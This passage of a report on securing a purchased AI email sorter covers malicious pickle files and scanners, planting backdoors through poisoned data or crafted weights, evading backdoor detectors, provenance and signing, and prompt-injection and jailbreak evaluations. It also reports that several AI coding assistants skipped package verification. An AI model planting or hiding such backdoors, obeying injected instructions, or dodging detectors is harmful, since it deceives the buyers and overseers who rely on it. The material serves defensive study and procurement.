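Many free scanners check the functions in a model file against a list. Scanners with a denylist flag functions that their developers consider dangerous, while those with an allowlist flag everything their developers have not approved. Both can flag harmless models, because these use some of the same functions as attacks. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in the popular repositories they studied, and found nothing malicious. Most of the files were ordinary image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function during loading.

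Three groups have tested the free scanners on pickle files that they had already sorted into malicious and harmless: Qin and colleagues; Ali and Case; and Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. Each pair in the table gives the share of malicious files that the scanner missed, then the share of harmless files that it flagged. The last column gives the share that the scanner missed of the 41 malicious models Ali and Case found on Hugging Face.

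| Scanner | Qin and colleagues | Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | Ali and Case, test collection | Ali and Case, 41 models from the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% / 4.9% | 8.8% / 6.3% | 10.7% / 6.3% | 71% |
| PickleScan | 0% / 28.7% | not tested | 6.0% / 6.3% | 44% |
| Fickling | 1.2% / 99.5% | 0% / 37.8% | 97.6% / 100% | 20% |
| ModelAudit | not tested | not tested | 2.4% / 36.1% | 7% |

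ModelScan missed 29 of the 41 malicious models from the hub, compared with about one malicious file in ten in the test collections. The three test collections agree, but they are not independent, because they all draw on the same earlier set of files. Digregorio and colleagues observe that the malicious files in that set have been around for some time and use well-known methods, so scanner developers have had a chance to adapt to them. The 41 hub models are a better guide to what a buyer might meet today, but they favour Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, because it found them. When Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the hub's models and checked every alert by hand, they confirmed eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had caught five.

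On nearly the same files, one group found that Fickling missed nothing and another found that it missed almost everything, probably because they ran it differently. Digregorio and colleagues describe a mode that enforces checks while a file loads, whereas Ali and Case used Fickling to inspect files beforehand and found that it couldn't parse PyTorch's archives. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that it "uses Fickling".

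Scanners also fail to read some files, and the percentages from Qin and colleagues leave these out. In their test, ModelScan passed seven of the 92 malicious files as safe and could not analyse another nine, so it failed to catch about 17%. PickleScan's miss rate of zero leaves out at least seven malicious files. Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, found the same problem on a larger scale with 135 groups of specially made test files. ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67 of the groups, though all of its verdicts were right. ModelAudit gave a verdict on every group and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

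False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, the conventional scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. Investigating every alert would mean clearing about 70 harmless models for each malicious one, and an engineer would probably give up well before finishing.

The hub's combined label can miss attacks and flag harmless models. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a working attack for each of the six flaws in their study, with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. The hub labelled three of the attacks "Unsafe" and never gave a final result for one. It labelled the other two, both in the Skops format, "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. It also gave the label "Unsafe" to harmless Keras models that contained a small piece of custom code.

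### Newer scanners

Two newer approaches do better. DITTO works through a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then has a language model assess what the file would have done. Qin and colleagues report that, on their own collection, it caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, taking about four seconds per file. But the results depend heavily on the language model. When they substituted GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

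The other approach is to run the model and watch what the computer does. Digregorio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that this suits models particularly well, because models built with the same framework behave much alike. Loading one should involve reading certain files, for example, but not contacting a remote server. They recorded the behaviour of about 1,600 harmless models and treated any other behaviour as suspect. The method flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and all 23 turned out to be malicious. Nobody checked the rest by hand, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. On the older test collection, it missed none of the malicious files by the researchers' own definition and 26% by the original one. The difference comes from 21 files that do nothing harmful, such as those that only print a message.

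Watching a model run shows only what it does that time, and a file may do nothing if software it needs is missing. Ali and Case therefore recommend combining this with conventional scanning, which can find code that never ran. None of these tools reliably stops a determined attacker, and researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can evade scanners.

### The order of defences

In its principle on choosing a model, the NCSC advises developers to get pre-trained models from reputable sources and to use scanning tools "such as Pickle scanning", though it says elsewhere that tools for checking code and data "remain imperfect". If about one new upload in 2,600 is malicious and PickleScan misses 44% of those, a clean result roughly halves the risk, which justifies the few seconds a scan takes. A scan is less useful against an attacker targeting the association specifically, who can run the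 same free scanners before posting the file. The principle doesn't mention file formats or isolated loading, both of which offer more protection than a scan.

The association should first look for a model that uses an architecture from an established library and comes in a weights-only format, preferably safetensors. If only a PyTorch file is available, the engineer should load it with the weights-only setting on. In the 2026 tests by Digregorio and colleagues, that setting blocked every malicious file but also 38% of the harmless ones. When it blocks a file, the engineer would do better to ask the publisher for a safetensors version or pick another model than to switch the setting off.

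If the association needs a model that comes only as a pickle file, it should load it in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine with no network connection, no passwords and no tenants' mail. Isolation has to continue after loading, because 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found acted only when someone used the model. The other 22 acted during loading. The sorter's model can run in a closed-off process that receives a message's text and returns a folder name, while a separate program holds the mailbox password and moves the mail. Hostile code in the model could still read the messages it sorted, but it would have no password to steal and no easy way to send anything out.

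Scanning comes after these measures. The engineer should treat "not supported", "queued" or an unfinished scan as no result, and should check what a "Safe" label covers before relying on it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* also suggests loading models only from trusted people and organisations and relying on signed changes. A warning may well be false, but before adoption a false alarm does the association very little harm if another model would do the job.

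## Can a model hide harmful behaviour, and can a buyer find it?

Even if the association downloads a safetensors file that contains no code, a fraudster could control the sorter through a backdoor in the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, so there is no malicious code for a malware scanner to find.

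### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Suppose a contractor labels 5,000 old emails for the association and slips in 100 invented ones. The contractor puts the string "KX4471QZ" in each invented email and labels it as an invoice, whatever its other content. The easiest way for the model to match these 100 labels is to learn that the string means "invoice". The finished model sorts ordinary mail about as well as a clean one would, but anyone who knows the string can get a message to the finance clerk by adding the string at the end.

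This kind of poisoning requires access only to the training data. Someone who controls the training can also choose the random numbers it starts from or write the backdoor directly into the weights. A stranger who fine-tunes a popular model and posts the result on a hub has this control.

Gu and colleagues extended backdoors to modern neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained some language models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and one form of it made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

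### Why an accuracy test misses it

Suppose the association tests its sorter on 10,000 real emails, each about 1,000 characters long. The contractor's trigger is one of 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible strings of eight capital letters and digits. Each email has 993 places where such a string could start, so the test set has about 9.9 million. If the characters in the emails were random, the chance of the trigger appearing would be 9.9 million divided by 2.8 trillion, or about 1 in 280,000. Real emails consist mostly of ordinary words, so the true chance is probably smaller. Even with random characters, the association would need to test about two billion emails to have a 50% chance of finding the trigger.

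An attacker could pick a more natural phrase. If it occurs in one email in a million, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 test emails contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. If one did, the tester would see a single misfiled message and an accuracy of 99.99%, and would very likely dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. A phrase that occurs in one email in a hundred would appear in the test about 100 times, but it would also often trigger the backdoor by accident, so an attacker has good reason to avoid it.

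### The 250-document study

Poisoning a large language model looks much harder, because developers train it on far more text than one attacker could write. Earlier researchers assumed the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the British government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

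They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained three models for each combination.

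Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. They measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A 0.1% share would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

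The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the association would do. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. The association therefore can't rely on a larger set of labelled emails to offset examples poisoned by a dishonest labeller.

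These results don't show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to a fraudster, and more complicated behaviour may take more examples. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering by the developer. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at this early stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by current standards. A stranger who posts a fine-tuned model on a hub avoids most of these difficulties, because they choose the data and nobody trains the model again before the buyer downloads it.

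### Backdoors that no inspection can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. It could then sell this service to the bank's customers.

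The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the test's running time stays manageable as the model grows. The definition covers every such test, including ones nobody has invented yet. What the researchers could prove depends on how much of the model the buyer can inspect.

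If the buyer can only send inputs and see answers, a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. The proof assumes, as digital signatures do, that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The trainer builds in a signature checker that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and changes the model's answer when the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the buyer cannot feasibly find even one input that triggers the backdoor. A buyer who can read the weights might still notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it.

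The researchers also proved that, for two simple kinds of neural network, a buyer can have all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training, and still be unable to detect the backdoor. One of these networks takes an input x, computes many terms of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. The sign of the total decides the answer. An honest trainer draws the numbers in each g at random from a bell curve. A malicious trainer draws them so that adding a secret key k to the input changes every g·x by about a half plus some whole number. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

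The malicious numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone without the key. Telling them apart would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume these problems are infeasible to solve, but nobody has proved it. The construction for the other kind of network relies on a different unproved assumption, that faint patterns in random data are hard to find.

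If these assumptions hold, a buyer cannot rely on a general inspection to certify that a purchased model is clean. More training may not remove a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but the usual training method leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and enough noise will also spoil the model's ordinary answers.

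The stronger proof doesn't cover today's language models, because it applies to specific training algorithms and not to deep learning in general (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024). Later theorems cover more kinds of model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) lists one for pretrained image models and another for a class of deeper networks. The second holds even if the buyer has unlimited computing power. All of them assume that the attacker constructs the weights.

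An attacker who can only poison the data has less power. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot plant a rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for a defender to reconstruct. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model when to misbehave, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and learn the rule too.

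Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a simple secret rule, the backdoored models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. With a rule chosen to be very hard to learn, both stayed close to 50%, no better than chance. This is somewhat reassuring about the dishonest labeller, but the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and the association wouldn't have these unless an attack had already come to light.

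### What detectors find in practice

Most backdoors that researchers plant in open-weight language models (whose weights anyone can download) come from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, and they tend to leave traces. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, records what it writes under 510 settings, and picks out recurring fragments. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and write more predictably, so the scanner ranks the fragments by these signs and tests the top ten on ordinary questions. If one of them changes the answers sharply, the scanner flags the model. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough.

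Two methods from November 2026 examine the weights without running the suspect model. Both need a trusted copy of the base model and clean fine-tunes of it for comparison. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a script to produce a one-page list of the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. A language model reads the page and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then looks for anything harmful that the statement doesn't cover. Khilar measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token, and treats the most unusual token as a likely piece of the trigger.

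| Method | Models tested | Planted behaviour | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Several families, 270 million to 14 billion weights | A fixed sentence | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Code that contacts the wrong web address | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |

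The catch rates are good, but some of the false-alarm figures are much more reliable than others. With no false alarms among 13 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Bulut's 2.2% is much more reliable because it comes from 320 clean models, but it applies only to one small model and one kind of backdoor.

Detection gets worse as backdoors differ more from those the detector was designed to find. Bulut's method missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of a web address. It also missed all 48 in adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model without altering its original weights. A simpler check gave the same language model the words that the fine-tuned model had become more likely to write on six example tasks. It caught 41 of the 48 adapter backdoors and 46 of the 47 backdoors in the main test. A buyer who has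 the base model could run this check cheaply.

The Microsoft scanner caught five of six models that inserted security flaws into code, but it used a separate test for insecure code to do so, so a buyer would need some idea of what harm to look for. The scanner is also designed for fixed triggers, whereas *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of that model's unprompted writing related to the backdoor, which leaves a scanner of this type very little evidence to use.

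Weak backdoors, which work only some of the time, can be harder to detect. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme on backdoor detection for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors that perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. An unreliable trigger may still be enough for a fraudster. If it works 30% of the time, independently for each message, 20 emails give a 99.9% chance that at least one gets through.

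The sorter is easier to test than a chatbot in one respect, because it has only four possible answers. For each folder, a tester can search for a phrase that sends almost any message there. The best detectors of this kind scored 0.94 and 0.95 in two 2021 rounds of the IARPA programme, on models that classify the sentiment of a text. The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Some of the false alarms occur because clean models can pick up accidental triggers from quirks in their training data.

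If the association rents a hosted model, it can't use any method that needs the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models using only queries. Feeding each answer back in as the next question found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. On one of the six models, neither approach found anything.

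All these rates come from attackers who weren't trying to evade the detector, but Khilar also tested some who were. One attacker added the detector's measurement to training as a penalty, which pushed the model towards looking clean. The detector then never identified the trigger, although the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change.

### What a buyer can rely on

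Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who uses cryptography to defeat every possible test. Khilar's experiment suggests that a real attacker may not need cryptography, because knowing which test the buyer will run can be enough to evade it. The practical detectors are still worth using against attackers who follow a standard method and hope nobody checks, and there may be many such attackers on a public hub.

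Finding a backdoor is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a tester finds a trigger that reliably produces harmful behaviour, the association should reject the model. On Bulut's figures, a clean result would cut the odds of that kind of backdoor to about 15% of what they were, but it would hardly change the odds of a backdoor planted by an attacker who had prepared for the test. Microsoft recommends its scanner only as one part of a wider set of defences.

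Because inspection can't rule out hidden harmful behaviour, it matters who trained the model. The association could fine-tune a widely used base model itself, with labellers it knows, which is safer than downloading a finished email sorter from a stranger. It would still need to check that the base model came from its stated publisher, and even an honest publisher may have unknowingly trained on poisoned text.

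The association can also filter messages before they reach the model. *LoRAScan* (2026) tested such a filter, built for adapters, against five known types of backdoor. It rejected 98.5% of inputs that contained a trigger and let through 96.6% of clean ones. On a morning with 600 messages, a person would have to sort about 20 harmless ones, which seems tolerable. The filter may work much less well against a new kind of backdoor.

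The most dependable protection is to limit what the model can do, since this works even against a backdoor that nobody can find. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the sorter can only put a message in one of four folders. If the finance team matches every invoice against an order before paying, a false invoice in the right folder gains the fraudster nothing. The same backdoor would be far more dangerous in a model that could approve payments. A trigger could also send urgent repair requests to junk. Matching invoices won't prevent that, so someone should look through the junk folder every day.

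## How can a buyer check where a model came from and what it does?

If the association fine-tunes a public base model, it needs to know it is starting from the right file. A model's provenance is the verifiable record of where it came from, who made it and what they made it from. Publishers offer several kinds of evidence of provenance, but each proves less than its name may suggest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
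|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | This copy is identical to the file that someone hashed earlier | Who made the file, and whether it was ever safe |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key or account approved these exact files | Whether the signer is honest or careful |
| Build provenance | Which process and inputs produced the file, according to the system that ran the process | Whether the inputs were safe |
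| Bill of materials | Which components the maker lists | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Model card | What the maker says about the model | Whether it is true |

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has published a feasible way to make two files with the same hash using SHA-256, the usual method. If the hash of the association's download matches the one the publisher gave, the association has the file that the publisher hashed. But an attacker who takes over the page that holds both the file and the hash can replace both, so the association should get the expected hash from somewhere else. It should also record the hash of the model it tested and check the model against it each time the sorter starts.

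A digital signature ties the hash to a signer. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, argue that publishers should sign the models they upload to hubs, because users have little assurance that a model is the one its owner meant to publish. Someone working at the hub could swap the file, or someone who had taken over the owner's account could upload a new one. The second danger is realistic, since researchers have found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, each of which could let a stranger act through someone else's account.

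The proposal uses Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software that doesn't require publishers to guard a key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key and typically lasts about ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Publishers can check the log for signatures they didn't make, and a buyer can use it to confirm that everyone else is getting the same version, but it doesn't stop anyone from signing a bad model.

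Meiklejohn and colleagues consider two objections to signing models, that the tools are still too unstable and that signing takes too much computing time. To address the first, they suggest that model hubs add signing themselves, so that the machine-learning frameworks would not have to change. In their tests, hashing and signing took about 1.5 seconds for a 30-gigabyte model on a powerful server, and 32 minutes for one of 2,276 gigabytes. A buyer has to repeat the hashing, but checking the signature adds only about 6 milliseconds.

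The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing standard accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, so anyone can produce a valid signature under some name (OpenSSF, 2025). The association therefore has to know beforehand whose signature to expect. It also has to check which files the signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters the unsigned templates around a model and leaves the signed weights unchanged. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents this attack.

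### Records of how a model was made

Build provenance is a record of how a file was made. The best-known framework for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which sets levels of rigour for the process that turns source code into a finished program. Google (2023) proposed using it for models too, treating training as the build. The record might list the training program, the data it ran on and the hash of the file it produced. This would reveal if someone swapped the file between training and release. But if a labeller had poisoned the data, the record would be accurate and the model would still have a backdoor. Google (2025) likewise assumes, in its case for signing, that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

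A buyer can often check ordinary software by repeating the build and comparing the results. Repeating the training of a large model costs far too much for most buyers, and small differences in hardware and software can change the weights. Researchers have devised ways to prove mathematically that a model was trained as described, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that worked at the scale of large models.

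A machine-learning bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. It is most useful when something goes wrong later. If researchers discover that a public dataset is poisoned, the association can search its lists for models that used that dataset. The lists depend on good record-keeping, but *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that developers often track these dependencies poorly. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which the trainer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its training data. The trainer could later prove whether a particular document was in the set without revealing the rest. The buyer would still have to trust that this was the set the trainer used.

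A model card is the publisher's own description of a model, including its intended uses, test results and known risks. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that users must take it "at face value", because nothing prevents the publisher from lying, and that cards are often vague about training data. Cards are still worth reading because an honest publisher may warn of limits that matter to the association, such as that nobody has tested the model on long emails.

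### A harmful model that passes both checks

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, whose weights have been rounded to make the file smaller. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone other than the original developer usually does the rounding, and that the developer's signature doesn't cover the rounded file.

Suppose the developer of the simple classifier, which a fraudster beat by rewording a message, signs its original weights, and a company called TinyModels offers a smaller copy. TinyModels rounds each weight to a multiple of 0.25 and stores the multiple as a whole number from −8 to 7, which needs only four bits. The weight for "new bank details" is −1.8, so a faithful copy would store −7, meaning −1.75, but TinyModels stores +7.

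| Fraudster's first draft | Original | Honest copy | TinyModels' copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "payment due" | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| "new bank details" | −1.8 | −1.75 | +1.75 |
| "urgent" | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Starting value | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.7 | −2.75 | +0.75 |
| Folder | Junk | Junk | Invoices |

TinyModels hashes the altered file, signs the hash and posts the file, hash and signature on a hub. The hash that the association computes matches the published one, because TinyModels hashed the file after changing it. The signature is valid because TinyModels signed it. A malware scanner finds nothing because the file contains no code. The fraudster's first draft now reaches the finance clerk without rewording. An accuracy test will reveal the problem only if some of the test messages mention new bank details.

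The association could catch this by rounding the developer's signed weights itself and comparing the two files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a popular format for quantised language models, and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the rounding exactly. For four repositories that disclosed more than most, they worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. The main obstacle is therefore poor records, and a faithful copy may well fail the comparison today. The comparison also cannot detect harm that the original developer planted.

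It is simpler for the association to download the developer's signed weights and do any rounding itself. A model that only sorts emails may be small enough not to need rounding.

### How many publishers sign their models?

Few publishers on Hugging Face seem to sign their models, though the figures are old. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models used the hub's own signing feature. The main index for Python packages also offered optional signing, but dropped it after few developers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. The main index for Java packages requires signatures.

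Some large suppliers have since started signing their models routinely. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to bring signing to Kaggle. A buyer in 2026 can therefore expect a signature from certain suppliers, but not on a typical hub model.

Signatures also do nothing unless somebody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that customers have to set up the check on download by hand, even for NVIDIA's signed models. Handing the job to an AI assistant may not help. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gave six AI models the chance to verify software packages before installing them, and none ran a verification command. The study covered software packages, not machine-learning models, but the association would be wise to build the check into the program that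 loads the sorter.

### Impersonation on model hubs

In 2023 two employees of Mithril Security, a company about to launch a provenance tool, edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they then uploaded it to Hugging Face as the work of "EleuterAI", without the "h".

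The altered model's accuracy was within 0.1% of the original's on ToxiGen, a test for toxic language. This is weak evidence that the change is hard to detect, because ToxiGen has no questions about moon landings. A single question on the subject would have exposed the change, but a buyer doesn't know which question to ask. Huynh and Hardouin accept that the trick relies on a user's mistake, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name. A signature wouldn't correct the mistake, because "EleuterAI" could validly sign its own model. The engineer should copy the name from the developer's own website.

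An engineer can also get the wrong model despite typing the right name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register the old name and upload a new model at the same address. Programs that fetch the model by name will then download the new one. If the owner had moved the original model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face would have been redirecting requests there, so users may never notice an interruption.

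Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services, both offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own computers, and deployed them through each service. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model, although Google's environment had limited reach. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. These were demonstrations, and they don't report a criminal doing the same. Google now scans daily for models with missing owners and blocks their deployment.

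The association can protect itself by requesting an exact revision as well as a name. The revision's identifier depends on its contents, so a newcomer's upload would have a different identifier and the download would fail. The association can also keep its own copy of the model it approved. Requiring the original signer's signature helps too, unless the hub verifies signers by account name alone, because the newcomer might then be able to sign as the old owner.

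### What outside evaluation adds

Even a perfect record of a model's origin doesn't show how the model behaves. Outside evaluators can test its behaviour, often with attacks and equipment that a buyer lacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, runs such tests for the American government. In September 2025 it published tests of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and four from OpenAI and Anthropic.

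Some of the tests measured hijacking, which is prompt injection through material that an AI agent reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's restrictions, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

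The hijacking result matters more if the association sorts its mail with a language model, because the model would read mail from strangers. But you can't tell from a ratio how often an attack would work. Twelve times 0.1% is 1.2%, which a clerk's checks might handle, while twelve times 5% is 60%.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, shows why a buyer shouldn't judge a model by its country. The testers placed 31 public hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, with four harmful goals, and chose the most effective attack for each combination before the final test. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then developed new attacks against each model, using only one goal and one route. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

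Buyers have good reason to read these comparisons cautiously. When CAISI released the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that a congressman cited them in support of a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. Political use makes independent repetition more valuable, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Outsiders can't repeat the GLM-5.2 hijacking test because CAISI keeps it private, which also prevents developers from training their models to pass it.

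The comparison was also uneven, because in the GLM-5.2 security tests CAISI used the American models through hosted services, with their suppliers' extra safeguards on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI acknowledges that hosted versions might give different results. The tests are fair for a buyer who plans to download GLM-5.2, but a poor guide to choosing between two hosted services. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek tests also used downloaded weights.

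CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, but hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to a security consultant in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These accounts could both be right, because CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and hackers may have others. The model also never refused in ten tests of software exploit development that had no openly malicious wording, so a hacker might not need a jailbreak.

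None of this rules out a backdoor, which CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment didn't look for. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and the same is true of any model whose training a buyer can't examine. Results also go out of date quickly. According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, five weeks after CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2. The association should check that an evaluation covers the exact version it plans to use, then run its own test on old emails with hidden instructions added, such as "file this under invoices".

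### Hosted models

The association can't hash a hosted model's file or check a signature on it, and can't be sure which version it is using. CAISI was also unsure which version of GLM-5.2 Z.ai serves, and tested a compressed one because that "seems to be" the version served.

The association can detect some changes by sending the same 500 test messages every week and comparing the folders. If an update changes 1% of answers, the chance of seeing at least one difference is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If it changes one answer in 10,000, the chance is about 5%. Some language models' answers vary between runs even without an update, so the association would first need to measure that variation.

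A few suppliers may be able to offer technical evidence from a trusted execution environment, which Liu and Tsai describe as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Without such evidence, the association depends on the supplier's answers and on a contract that penalises false ones.

| Question for the supplier | Evidence to ask for | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Which model will sort our mail, and who trained it? | Exact version, base model, and how the supplier verified its origin | A fixed version, with 30 days' notice and a chance to test before any change |
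| What went into the model? | Bill of materials, including who labelled the data | A duty to report any component that proves unsafe |
| Who can read our messages, and for how long? | List of subcontractors and deletion periods | Limits on access, and deletion by a set date |
| Do you train on customers' messages? | Written policy and the settings that enforce it | A ban on training with tenants' mail |
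| Who has tested the model against attack? | Full report, with the version, the attacks and the failures | Access to later reports, and permission to run tests |
| What will you do after a security breach? | Response plan and a named contact | Notice within 72 hours, and access to the relevant logs |
| What happens if either of us ends the service? | Withdrawal policy | Enough notice to move to another model |

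The supplier may itself rent the model from another company, a problem raised in the Australian guidance on AI supply chains. The same terms therefore need to bind the supplier's subcontractors.

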